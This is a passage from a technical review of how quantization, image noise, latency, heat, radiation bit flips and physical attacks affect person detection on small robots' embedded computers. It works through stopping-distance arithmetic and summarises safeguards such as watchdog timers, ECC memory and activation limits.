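On clean images, INT8 quantization lowered the nano model's score by 18% and the extra-large model's by 6%. Medium noise then lowered the nano model's INT8 score by about 60%. The extra-large model at full precision scored 0.401 on noisy images, almost as high as the nano model on clean ones.

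Under noise, model size matters more than number format. Switching from FP32 to INT8 lowers the score by 0.02 to 0.06, while switching from the extra-large model to the nano model lowers it by 0.24. The small model in INT8 scores higher than the nano model in FP32, and the medium model in INT8 scores higher than the small one in FP32. Among the larger sizes, moving up a size no longer makes up for the loss from INT8, but few of those models would run fast enough on a small robot.

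The heavy noise has a standard deviation of 35 to 55 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which gives a mid-grey pixel a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3. Photon noise alone would produce that ratio at around eight photons per pixel. Lighter noise, with a standard deviation of 10 to 30, lowered the nano model's score by 24.5% in FP32 and 29.4% in INT8. At both noise levels and for every model size, INT8 lost a larger share of its score than FP32, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

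The other kinds of image damage had less effect. Medium blur removed 11% to 15%, and the small and medium models lost slightly less in INT8 than in FP32. Low contrast and compression mostly removed less than 2%. This suggests that noise harms detection in dark images more than low contrast does, although a dark street can reduce contrast much further than this test did.

Karimov and colleagues also tried to prepare the INT8 models for bad images. They set the ranges once with 1,000 clean images and once with an equal mix of clean and degraded ones. For the nano and small models, the results were practically identical. With the mix, the extra-large model's score rose from 0.340 to 0.362 under medium noise but fell from 0.520 to 0.503 on clean images. Under light noise, the mix seemed to help the large model and harm the medium one. However, both models scored almost the same with either set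 of images in every other test, so these two differences are as likely to be errors in the table as real effects. Adding degraded images therefore brought no consistent gain, at least with the default range-setting method in TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for compiling networks.

The scores for dynamic ranges match those for FP32 in every published digit. That would be surprising if the network had computed with 8-bit numbers, so these scores are poor evidence that dynamic ranges preserve accuracy. All the scores are averages over 80 classes, so they don't show how many people each model missed, or how many of those people appeared small in the image.

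### Crowd counters and classifiers

Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, ran a broader test on a related task, counting people in crowds. They applied 23 kinds of corruption at three strengths to four image collections and ran 26 counting networks in FP32, FP16 and INT8. The corruptions increased the counting error less with INT8 than with FP32 in 60 of the 104 pairs of network and collection, and more in the other 44, a split that chance could easily produce. FP16 barely changed the effect of the corruptions.

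This is more consistent with the YOLO12 results than it seems. Hasan and Peng averaged over all corruptions, whereas Karimov and colleagues found a consistent disadvantage for INT8 only under noise. Noise was also among the corruptions for which INT8 raised or lowered the counting error most. However, counts can hide detection errors, because a missed person and a false alarm cancel out. Four of the networks mark each person's position, so their misses and false alarms can be measured separately. In FP32, the corruptions lowered these networks' recall by 0.052 on average and their precision by only 0.013, which means the added errors were mostly missed people.

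Studies of image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without locating it, disagree about how much compression reduces accuracy on altered or unusual images. *Recti-Q* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization hardly affected standard test scores but lowered one classifier's accuracy by over four points on sketches and substantially on corrupted photographs. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva and Santos Neto, 2025) found that some combinations of quantization, pruning and weight clustering (making many parameters share one value) preserved or improved accuracy on corrupted images. That study used the tiny pictures of the CIFAR collections, while a robot's detector has to find a small person in a large scene. Neither result replaces testing the detector itself.

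### INT8 is not always faster

FP16 was faster than INT8 at every model size in Karimov and colleagues' measurements, although they write that static INT8 reduced running time the most. The nano model took 3.8 milliseconds per image in FP32, 2.6 in INT8 and 2.2 in FP16, and FP16 lost almost no accuracy. They used a desktop graphics card, so these times don't apply to a robot's computer.

*Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) found no speed advantage for INT8 on an actual Jetson Orin Nano Super either. YOLO26s processed a picture of fruit in about 6.1 milliseconds in INT8 and 6.2 in FP16. Compared with the original FP32 model, INT8 lowered mAP by 0.021 to 0.039 and FP16 by at most 0.005, but INT8 used 12% to 14% less energy than FP16. On a Jetson Orin NX, Hasan and Peng found that INT8 was slower than FP16 in 17 of 104 cases, and in 13 of those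 17 it also used more energy.

One reason may be that some layers remain in 16 or 32 bits, so the computer has to convert numbers between those formats and INT8. In *CrowdCC*, networks with more conversion steps for their size gained less from INT8, although Hasan and Peng did not isolate the conversions as the cause. Speed also depends on how developers pass the ranges to TensorRT. In *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition*, the same detector took 3.91 milliseconds when its network file contained explicit conversion steps and 2.67 milliseconds when TensorRT received the ranges separately.

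INT8 helps more on computers without such a graphics processor. On the Raspberry Pi 4, the repaired cucumber detector took 1.4 seconds per image instead of 1.9 and needed 15 MB of storage instead of 42. The average error in cucumber length rose from 0.82 to 1.12 cm, but with only seven cucumbers this could be chance.

### Recovering lost detections

If a robot needs INT8, its developers should choose the confidence threshold again after quantization. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) describes a ship detector for satellites that lost about 8 points of recall on its embedded board, while precision stayed the same or rose slightly. The quantized network still responded to most of the missed ships, but with scores below the old threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovered most of them but produced more false alarms, which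 on a robot would cause needless stops.

*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) proposed quantization-aware training, which imitates the rounding during training so that the network can adapt to it. The method needs the training data and more computing time, and it doesn't make up for a bad range. Jafari and colleagues had trained their drone detector this way, and the moving average still halved its score. Karimov and colleagues left a comparison with this method to future work, so their results don't show whether it would protect a detector against noise.

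On a Jetson, FP16 avoids most of these problems. It is also faster than FP32, which leaves time to run a larger model. Using a larger model helped far more under noise than any change to the ranges did. On the desktop card, the small YOLO12 model in FP16 took 3.5 milliseconds, slightly less than the nano model in FP32, and scored 0.252 on noisy images, compared with 0.165 for the nano model.

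## Delay, heat and stopping distance

A robot can detect a person correctly and still hit them, because it keeps moving while it captures the image, processes it and reacts. Suppose a delay of t seconds passes between a person coming into view and the brakes taking hold. During this time the robot continues at its speed v and covers a distance of vt. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a, which takes v / a seconds at an average speed of v / 2, so it travels another v² / (2a). The stopping distance is

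d = vt + v² / (2a)

For an assumed sidewalk robot that travels at 2.2 m/s (about 8 km/h) and brakes at 2 m/s², a delay of 0.3 seconds gives

d = 2.2 × 0.3 + 2.2² / (2 × 2) = 0.66 + 1.21 ≈ 1.9 m

With a delay of one second, the robot needs 3.4 metres to stop. A wet slope that halves the deceleration doubles the braking distance to 2.4 metres.

These distances are enough only if the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers another 2 metres in the 1.4 seconds the robot needs to stop with the shorter delay, so the robot has to detect them 3.8 metres away. With a one-second delay, that distance increases to about 6.4 metres.

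### Adding up the delay

Suppose the robot's network processes 12.5 images per second, or one every 80 milliseconds, and its tracker accepts a person after three detections in a row. If the person steps into view just after the network has started on an image, the delay might be made up as follows.

| Stage | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the network to finish the previous image | 80 ms |
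| Exposure | 33 ms |
| Preparing the image and running the network | 80 ms |
| Two more images to confirm the detection | 160 ms |
| Planning and applying the brakes | 100 ms |
| Total | 453 ms |

The robot covers a metre in this time and needs 2.2 metres to stop. The network's running time, the figure developers usually publish, makes up less than a fifth of the total time. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) reports a similar gap measured on a real device, a cane for blind users that runs a detector on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W. The network takes 120 to 140 milliseconds, but the whole process takes 300 to 350.

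A queue of unprocessed frames can add far more delay. If the camera delivers 30 frames per second and the software stores them all in order, a network that processes 12.5 per second falls further and further behind. After ten seconds it is working on a frame that is almost six seconds old. The network still produces 12.5 results per second, so measuring its output rate won't detect the delay. Software for a moving robot should therefore keep only the newest frame.

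### The slowest frame in a hundred

An average delay can hide occasional long ones, so engineers also report the 99th percentile (p99), the delay that 99% of frames do not exceed. At ten frames per second, about one frame every ten seconds takes longer than the p99, and that frame can coincide with a person stepping in front of the robot.

Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, measured how other work on the same computer changes these times. He ran a small image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, once on its main processor (CPU) and once on its graphics processor (GPU), and gave the CPU extra work. The table shows the times for the CPU version.

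| Extra load | Average | p99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| 25% of the CPU | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| 75% of the CPU | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU, memory, disk and Bluetooth together | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

A light load of 25% slightly more than doubled the average delay but made the p99 delay six times as long. The classifier's answers did not change under any load, so testing accuracy alone would not have detected the slowdown. On the GPU, the average stayed at about 10.6 milliseconds and the p99 at 10.9. Moving the network to the GPU is probably a good idea, but the two versions also used different software and number formats, which may explain part of the improvement. Swami did not test a detector, which needs more computation than this classifier.

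Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), however, explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that GPU delays vary widely, especially when several networks share one GPU, because designers optimise GPUs and their software for average speed rather than for the worst case. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*, Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025) ran several vision networks at once on a Jetson Nano and a Jetson Orin Nano. They found that the CPU often held up the GPU, because the CPU has to schedule the programs that send it work. Swami's classifier ran only ten times a second and left the GPU idle for most of that time, which may explain why Swami saw no delays. Chakraborty and colleagues fed their networks images continuously, and a robot that runs a second network to check its detector is closer to the situation they tested.

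The CPU and GPU on these boards also share one memory. When both need data at once, one has to wait, even if neither is short of computing power. *Ripple* (2026) measured this on the GB10, a much larger chip than small robots carry. A heavy stream of GPU data raised the average time for the CPU to fetch a value from memory from 126 to 284 nanoseconds, but did not slow a calculation that needed no memory. Ordinary robot tasks slowed much less. When three ran side by side, their p99 times rose by 2% to 7%. A small board has slower memory, so the same tasks would probably slow each other more.

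Saving video can also cause problems. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) timed a network on a Jetson by having the board switch on an electrical pin while the network ran and measuring the pulse with a separate instrument. All three runs with heavy writing to storage had failures, although the recording computer may have caused those in one run. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but developers whose robots save video should measure the delay while the robot is recording.

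### How heat slows the computer

A processor turns nearly all the power it draws into heat. If it gets too hot, its built-in software lowers the clock speed, which is called thermal throttling. This reduces the power and protects the chip but makes every calculation take longer. A Raspberry Pi 4B starts to throttle at 80 °C and can lower its clock in steps from 1.5 GHz to 0.6 GHz.

Benoit-Cattin, Velasco-Montero and Fernández-Berni (2020), in *Impact of Thermal Throttling on Long-Term Visual Inference*, ran image classifiers on this board without a fan, in a room at 27 to 29 °C. In one typical test, the processor reached 80 °C after about 50 seconds. The frame rate then fell from 16 to 10 frames per second and took about 1,000 seconds to settle there. With a fan, the board never throttled. In outdoor tests without a fan, at air temperatures from 22 to 36 °C, the frame rate fell by up to 27.7%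 from its maximum.

The newer Raspberry Pi 5 also slows down when it overheats. In *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, Marasini and Zhou (2026) ran the detector YOLOv8n on one for 30 minutes at a room temperature of about 23 °C. Without a fan, the chip settled at 84.8 °C, recorded 1,823 throttling events and processed 12.3 frames per second. With a fan, it stayed at 63.4 °C and processed 14.5 frames per second.

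This difference in frame rate has a modest effect on stopping distance. Each frame takes 12 milliseconds longer without the fan, during which the sidewalk robot moves less than 3 cm. If the robot has to finish processing one image and then needs three detections before it stops, the delay occurs about four times and adds 11 cm. On the older board, the drop from 16 to 10 frames per second would add 33 cm under the same assumptions. These figures use average frame times, and neither study reports how long the slowest frames took.

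Marasini and Zhou also tried lowering the clock before the chip overheated. At 23 °C, with the clock fixed at 1.8 GHz instead of 2.4 GHz, the board did not throttle. It processed 12.1 frames per second, almost as many as when it throttled, and used 12% less power. But in single trial runs at 31 °C, the board throttled heavily even at 1.8 GHz, and a program that could lower the clock to 1.5 GHz failed to prevent throttling from 27 °C upwards. A summer pavement is often warmer than 27 °C, and a closed housing in the sun is even warmer.

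Not every fanless board overheats. Kaur and colleagues ran their quantized cucumber detector on a Raspberry Pi 4 for 30 minutes in a room at 21 °C, and the chip never exceeded 53 °C. The cooler room, the software and the fitted cooling may all have contributed. Moving the network off the CPU can also help. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running an image-description model on its CPU began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes and lost about 24% of its speed, a slowdown that a ten-minute test would have missed. With an added neural-network accelerator, it stayed below 56 °C and kept its speed.

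### Extreme heat and tight deadlines

Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, simulated a robot in the desert around Phoenix. Their model of the chip rests on the relation

final chip temperature = air temperature + thermal resistance × power

They assumed a thermal resistance of 2 °C per watt and a power of 25 watts for the largest detector, so the chip settles 50 °C above the air around it. In air at 45 °C it would reach 95 °C, but it throttles at 90 °C. The gap to the final temperature shrinks by a factor of e every 30 seconds. A chip that idles at 55 °C therefore starts to throttle after

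30 × ln(40 / 5) ≈ 62 seconds

In the simulation, a robot that always used the largest detector went up to 12.5 seconds without an on-time result. In air at 55 °C, it went 91 seconds without one.

These gaps depend heavily on the deadline. Roy and colleagues set it at the large detector's median time on a cool chip, so about half of its results were late before the chip warmed up. They also tried a 25% longer deadline with a program that switched to a smaller detector or image after a slow frame. Only 0.5% of results were then late at 45 °C and 1% at 55 °C, although the chip was throttling for 12% and 36% of the time. However, smaller detectors and images miss more people.

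The program can also read the temperature and switch before the chip throttles. Roy and colleagues chose a fixed limit of 88 °C for one chip, and it was enough on that chip. On a chip with 20% more thermal resistance, the same limit allowed throttling for up to 29% of the time at 55 °C. A program that used the second chip's measured properties to forecast its temperature five seconds ahead prevented all throttling.

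These results come from a simulation with assumed values. Roy and colleagues had no Jetson and checked the heating model on a laptop, which never throttled. Their simulated clock also advances by only 0.1 seconds per frame, although the large detector takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the gap lengths are approximate. They cite a test of a real Jetson AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure set to 40 °C. The board throttled under an artificial load but not when running a YOLOv8 detector, which drew about half the power. On the same type of board, *ThermE* (2026) ran a language model at 48 °C and found that the built-in protection activated only after the chip had used up most of its thermal margin, then lowered the clock speeds in stages.

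### Faulty images on a Jetson Nano

The most detailed measurements from a small robot's own computer come from the warehouse rover. Pasandideh and colleagues ran three detectors on its Jetson Nano, using up to 212,205 images per run from VisionFault, a collection of faulty images. They recorded power, temperature and running time, and compared them with a baseline run. The table gives averages for the object detection runs, except in the last column, which gives the 95th percentile of the running time, averaged over the image folders.

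| Detector | Retention | Added power | CPU temperature | p95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10s | 89.1% | 0.0 W | 40.1 °C | 29.5 ms |
| YOLOv11s | 91.5% | 0.9 W | 42.5 °C | 27.0 ms |
| YOLO2026n | 92.4% | 1.4 W | 39.0 °C | 26.6 ms |

The 99th-percentile latency was between 29 and 31 milliseconds for all three models, though latency for YOLOv11s occasionally spiked up to 25 milliseconds above the baseline. The board never came close to throttling. Pasandideh and colleagues conclude that YOLO2026n is the strongest candidate for safety-critical use.

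The stable running times are expected because these networks perform the same arithmetic on a black image as on a sharp one. Only later steps, such as removing overlapping boxes, depend on the image's content, and an attacker can slow that step with an image that produces thousands of boxes. The experiment did not include hot air, competing programs or other conditions that slow a computer. The GPU was also busy only about 23% of the time, so the low temperatures don't show how the board would perform under a full load.

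Pasandideh and colleagues define retention only as the fraction of "baseline objects" that the detector still finds in the faulty images. They don't say whether these are all the objects a person marked or only those the detector found in the clean images. If they are only those the detector found, retention could be quite different from recall. A detector that finds 60 of 100 people in clean images and retains 92.4% of them still finds about 55, and the 40 it missed from the start don't count against it. The definition also leaves out false alarms and doesn't say how closely a box has to match.

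Even perfect retention would not show that the rover is safe, since its detector has no influence on the motors. The ultrasonic sensor that does stop the wheels triggers only at 4 cm. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s and with the sidewalk robot's deceleration of 2 m/s², the rover would need

0.8² / (2 × 2) = 0.16 m

to stop, even without any delay. To stop within 4 cm, it would have to brake at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car in an emergency stop on dry asphalt. At its lowest speed of 0.3 m/s it needs only 2.3 cm, which leaves 58 milliseconds for the sensor and motors to react. The 4 cm limit may therefore work when the rover creeps around a bend, but probably not on a straight.

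### Timestamps, deadlines and watchdogs

To detect a late result, the robot needs the time at which the camera captured the image. The camera software can attach a timestamp to each frame, which stays with the boxes the network produces. The planner subtracts the timestamp from the current time to get the result's age. The timestamp has to be taken at exposure, because a frame stamped after waiting in a queue looks newer than it is. If the camera and planner run on separate computers, their clocks have to be synchronized.

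The stopping distance then gives a deadline. Suppose the sidewalk robot reliably detects people at 3.5 metres and should stop half a metre in front of someone standing still. That leaves 3 metres, of which braking takes 1.21, so the total delay can be at most

(3 − 1.21) / 2.2 ≈ 0.81 s

In the earlier example, confirming the detection and applying the brakes take 0.26 seconds, so the first result has to arrive within about 0.55 seconds of the person coming into view. If the computer can't meet this deadline on its slowest frames, the robot has to drive more slowly.

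Checking the age of each result as it arrives cannot detect a crashed program, because no new results arrive. A watchdog timer detects the crash by counting down continuously and triggering a response, such as braking, if the program does not reset it before it reaches zero. The program should reset the timer only after processing a frame with a new timestamp. Otherwise, a detector that keeps analysing the same old frame would keep resetting the timer, and the robot would keep moving.

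The watchdog also has to keep working when the main computer is overloaded. Nesti and colleagues divide one chip into two isolated parts. One runs Linux and the neural networks, and the other runs the safety functions on a system with predictable timing. The second part has its own share of processor time and memory, so it can still take over when a network misses its deadline. A cheaper robot could run the safety functions on a separate microcontroller instead.

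The watchdog's timeout, the time it waits before responding, is a compromise between needless stops and slow reactions to real failures. In Swami's test with 25% CPU load, just over 1% of images took longer than 110 milliseconds. At that rate, a robot that processes ten images per second with a 110-millisecond timeout would stop more than 360 times an hour, although nothing is broken. Tests only on an idle computer, where the p99 was 18.6 milliseconds, would not reveal this problem. Raising the timeout to 500 milliseconds would avoid most of these stops, but the robot could travel up to 86 cm further before reacting to a real failure.

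In *When Timeouts Fail*, Pourreza and Narasimhan studied this problem on a Raspberry Pi 4B and a Jetson Nano. According to a summary by Pasandideh and colleagues, the experiments ran six programs, including the older detector YOLOv3, while overloading the processor, memory or disk. Tight timeouts produced false-alarm rates of up to 30% in fault-free runs, and competition for memory caused the most errors. This suggests developers should choose a timeout while the robot is running everything it will run on the street.

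Programs on networked computers often send regular "heartbeat" messages to show that they are still running. In *Accurate Timeout Detection Despite Arbitrary Processing Delays*, Ma and Wang propose a way to avoid false alarms when these messages are late. Before reporting a failure, the receiver checks whether a heartbeat is waiting to be processed. A sender that can't send its heartbeats in time blocks itself. Ma and Wang prove that these two steps prevent false reports however long the operating system delays a message, which allows shorter timeouts. A robot could use the method to avoid restarting a detector that is only slow, but it would still have to brake, because a person may have stepped in front of it since the last usable image.

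## Bit errors and deliberate attacks

A robot's computer can finish detection on time and still return the wrong bounding boxes. Radiation or a worn memory cell can change one of the network's numbers, or an attacker can tamper with the scene, the camera or the network itself. Engineers can estimate how often accidental errors happen and add protection until those errors are rare enough, but this doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker chooses the error that does the most harm.

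### How a flipped bit changes a number

Neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in a chip can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. The flip doesn't damage the memory cell, which works again once the computer writes a new value to it. A worn or defective cell can instead stay stuck at 0 or 1. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) point out in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* that the problem grows as manufacturers make circuits smaller and run them at lower voltages.

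The harm depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is stored as 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, which changes the value to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

| Format | Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
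|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP32 | Next exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| FP32 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| FP32 | Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| FP16 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| INT8, range −6 to 6 | Top bit | −5.5 |

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped bits in three FP32 image classifiers. When the flipped bit was in a parameter, almost all the wrong answers came from the top exponent bit. Trained parameters are close to zero, so this bit is always 0, and flipping it always produces a huge number that overwhelms the other values in later layers. Flipping one of the next few exponent bits usually shrinks the parameter to almost zero, which a network with millions of parameters tolerates.

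In INT8, flipping the top bit shifts a number by 128 steps, about half the range. The result is wrong but still within the range the next layer could receive in normal operation. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) compares this limiting effect of INT8 scaling to a shock absorber. But the step size is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in its top exponent bit would distort every value that depends on it.

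### Why average scores hide the damage

In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) measured how single bit flips affect object detectors. They ran YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN in FP32 on 1,000 images from each test dataset, flipping one random bit per image in either a parameter or an activation. In one example, a single flip erased every bounding box in a street scene.

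Bit flips in the activations of Faster R-CNN changed its mAP on the KITTI street images by less than 0.1%. The flips altered the detections in 0.7% of the images, and in those images the detector lost a third of its correct boxes on average. mAP barely changed because the lost boxes were only about 0.2% of the correct boxes in the whole test. In any one of the affected images, though, the detector may miss a person in front of the robot.

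In another setup, average precision exaggerated the damage. Bit flips in YOLOv3's parameters lowered its average precision on KITTI from 89.4% to 34.4% at an IoU of 0.5, but Qutub and colleagues show an example from this setup in which only 3.2% of the images had altered detections. Those images contained dozens of false boxes with confidence scores close to 1, which ranked first and so lowered precision at every level of recall.

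Qutub and colleagues therefore count images instead of boxes:

corrupted share = images with a changed number of misses or false alarms / all images tested

They compare the network's result for each image with and without the flip, ignoring the confidence scores. If the flip produces infinity or an undefined number, they count the image separately, because software can easily detect such values. The share of corrupted images was between 0.4% and 1.8% for flipped activations and between 1.5% and 4.2% for flipped parameters. These figures assume a bit has already flipped, so they don't measure how often bits flip. An image with one extra false alarm also counts the same as an image with ten missed people, so a developer needs the number of lost boxes as well.

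When a flipped bit in a parameter changed the output of YOLOv3 on KITTI, false boxes covered 81% of the image on average, and a robot would probably brake. Faster R-CNN instead lost correct boxes and added almost no false ones, so a robot would drive on.

A flipped parameter affects every image until the computer reloads the network, whereas a flipped activation affects only one image, and the tracker can bridge the gap if it is already following the person. Qutub and colleagues studied lasting errors by running YOLOv3 on a 126-frame driving video with one bit stuck at 1. A stuck bit in a parameter had a 3% chance of creating a false object that persisted for about half a second or more. Nearly all of this risk came from the top exponent bit, one of 32, which created such an object 96% of the time. Lasting misses were much less common.

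### How often radiation changes a detection

To measure real error rates, researchers put a computer in a neutron beam that delivers many years of natural radiation within hours. Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, did this with a Coral USB accelerator, which computes in INT8, while the Raspberry Pi 4 that controlled it stayed outside the beam. From the number of errors, they calculated the area over which a neutron would cause one. For both detectors they tested, this area was about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ square centimetres. At sea level, about 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour, which gives

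5.5 × 10⁻⁸ × 13 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷ errors per hour

or about 700 per billion hours. Few of them mattered. Only 4.7% of the errors in one detector, MobileDet, and 0.7% in the other, MobileNet V2, added or removed an object, changed its class or moved its box far from its place. That leaves about 34 altered detections per billion hours for MobileDet and 5 for MobileNet V2.

A fleet of 10,000 robots, each driving ten hours a day, accumulates 36.5 million hours a year. With MobileDet, the fleet would have about one altered detection a year, usually when nobody is in front of the robot. Poor light causes far more misses. The estimate of altered detections covers only the accelerator, and the Raspberry Pi's processor and memory would add errors.

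Most errors were harmless because they were small. When Rech Junior and colleagues ran single convolutions, the basic operation of these networks, 91% of the errors changed a value by exactly one step. Retraining MobileNet V2 on 14 classes instead of 90 reduced its output errors by about 40%. This approach suits a robot that needs to recognise only a few kinds of object. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested a newer type of network on the same chip in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*. Larger models were more likely to produce output errors, according to ISIS Neutron and Muon Source's *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*.

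Altitude also affects the error rate, because the atmosphere absorbs neutrons. *Assessment of radiation induced soft error* (2024) irradiated an obstacle detector for small uncrewed boats and observed 77 failures from silent errors, including missed objects and false detections. It estimates 34.3 such errors per billion hours at sea level and 308.6 at Lake Titicaca, about 3,800 metres up.

Graphics processors may do worse than the Coral. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports neutron tests on two data-centre cards, which are much larger than the graphics processor on a Jetson. On one of them, 21% of YOLOv3's silent errors in FP16 and 27% in FP32 altered the detections, compared with less than 5% on the Coral. A neutron that hits the scheduling circuits can corrupt 32 parallel calculations at once,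 filling a whole block of a layer's output with wrong values. Crashes were more common than silent errors on these cards, but on the Coral they were far rarer than silent errors.

Simulations that flip one bit at a time also underestimate how often errors alter detections, because they leave out these block errors. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues simulated a mix of larger errors, the share that altered detections was 3.5 times as high as with single flips in FP16 and 8.7 times as high in FP32, close to what they had measured in the beam. Qutub and colleagues flipped single bits, so their figures may understate the risk on a graphics processor.

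Estimates of how often memory bits flip also vary. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a rate for SRAM, a fast type of memory, that would cause about one flip a month in a network with 10 million 32-bit parameters. They also cite a 10% chance of at least one flip a month for a network of that size, which implies a rate about ten times lower. A developer who needs a reliable figure has to get it for the specific chip being used.

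### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes the common version, which can correct one flipped bit in a group and can detect two but not correct them. This version typically needs 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, or 12.5% more memory.

ECC does little against errors that arise outside the protected memory. In the beam tests on the older data-centre card, it reduced silent errors by 14% to 22%, depending on the network, but did not reduce those that altered the detections. For YOLOv1, the share of silent errors that altered detections rose from 8% without ECC to 61% with it, while total silent errors fell by 21%. These figures imply that ECC made altered detections about six times as frequent, which is hard to explain and may reflect a small number of recorded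 errors. ECC also raised the number of crashes by up to 30%, because a program stops when the memory detects two bit flips it can't correct. On a robot, the watchdog timer would then have to trigger the brakes.

A board with ECC in its main memory may still lack it elsewhere. Rech Junior and colleagues note that the Coral's input buffers have none, so data inside the accelerator would be unprotected even if the host computer's memory were fully protected. Developers need to check the data sheet for the exact module and find out which memories ECC covers and whether it is switched on.

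### Limits on activation values

Since the most harmful bit flips produce enormous numbers, software can look for values that are too large. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) introduced Ranger, a method that corrects many errors by limiting the values in selected layers, without repeating the calculation. In its example, one error in a network that steers a car changed the steering angle from about 157 degrees to −46.

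Geissler and colleagues set such limits by running 143,000 training images through their classifiers and recording the largest activation at each protected point. In one network, no limit was higher than 45, so a value of 10³⁸ was easy to spot. The software replaced it with the limit or with zero. Checking against the limits detected over 99% of the parameter bit flips that changed an answer, and it raised no false alarms on undamaged test images.

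The tests used classifiers, so they don't show how many lost detections of people the method would restore in a detector. A bit flip that weakens the response to a person goes unnoticed because the activations stay below the limit. A noisy or overexposed image could also push correct activations past limits that developers set with good images, and the software would then cut them off. Developers should test the limits on degraded images before relying on them.

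Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) present a related monitor in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*. It checks the distribution of activations in as few as two layers and can add as little as 0.3% to the running time. They report that, at best, about 96% of its warnings were correct and it caught about 98% of the errors, which included corrupted images as well as memory faults.

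### Computing everything twice

A robot can also run the network twice on each image and compare the results. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues describe full duplication as highly effective but requiring too much memory and computation to be practical. If both runs share one processor, the processing time also doubles, from 80 to 160 milliseconds per image for the sidewalk robot in the earlier example. Waiting for the network, processing the first image and confirming the detection with two more would then take 640 milliseconds instead of 320, and the robot would travel another 70 cm before it stopped.

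This is probably not worthwhile for a small robot, because it would lengthen every emergency stop to catch an error that occurs about once in 30 million hours on the Coral. If the computer stored the parameters only once, both runs would also use the same copy, so a flipped bit in a parameter would produce the same wrong answer twice.

Triplication uses three copies of a circuit and takes the majority output, so a fault in one copy can be corrected. In *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, Brown (2026) tested YOLO on a chip whose circuits developers can configure. In one design, 2.55% of random faults in the configuration memory affected the detector, and triplication lowered this share by a factor of four to five. Triplication needs roughly three times as much of the protected circuitry, and some faults still affected the detector.

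Checking the parameters takes much less computation. The computer can store a checksum, a short number calculated from a group of parameters, and recalculate it regularly while the robot is running. If the new value differs from the stored one, the computer reloads the network. This detects the bit flips that would otherwise last longest. Checksums and activation limits together are a sensible minimum for a board without ECC.

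### Patterns in the scene

An attacker can design a printed pattern that lowers a detector's score for a person below the confidence threshold, even though people can still see that person clearly. Other patterns can make a detector report an object that is not there.

The pattern works only if the camera can resolve it. With the 554-pixel focal length from the earlier example, which used a 640-pixel input, a print 40 cm wide covers 111 pixels at two metres but only 22 at ten metres. The camera therefore resolves the pattern best at short distances, where a slow robot most needs its detector. Folds in clothing, blur, shadows and a sideways view distort the pattern, so the success rate measured with a flat print facing the camera may be much higher than the rate for someone wearing the pattern and walking past. A pattern designed for one network may also fail against another.

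An attacker has little reason to fake a person, since anybody can stop a delivery robot by standing in front of it. A pattern that hides a person from the detector is more dangerous, mostly to the wearer. Someone might wear one to avoid surveillance cameras without thinking of robots.

Developers can train the detector on images with such patterns, but this helps mainly against patterns similar to those in training, and an attacker can design a new one. A range sensor that can stop the wheels is a more dependable defence because a printed pattern doesn't change the distance to the person wearing it. The sensor only helps if it triggers early enough, and the warehouse rover's 4 cm limit triggers too late.

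### Light and sound aimed at the camera

A strong light aimed at the lens overexposes the image and hides people, as ordinary glare does. A second camera helps only if the software can work without the first. Many cameras also read the image row by row, so a rapidly flickering light can create stripes across it.

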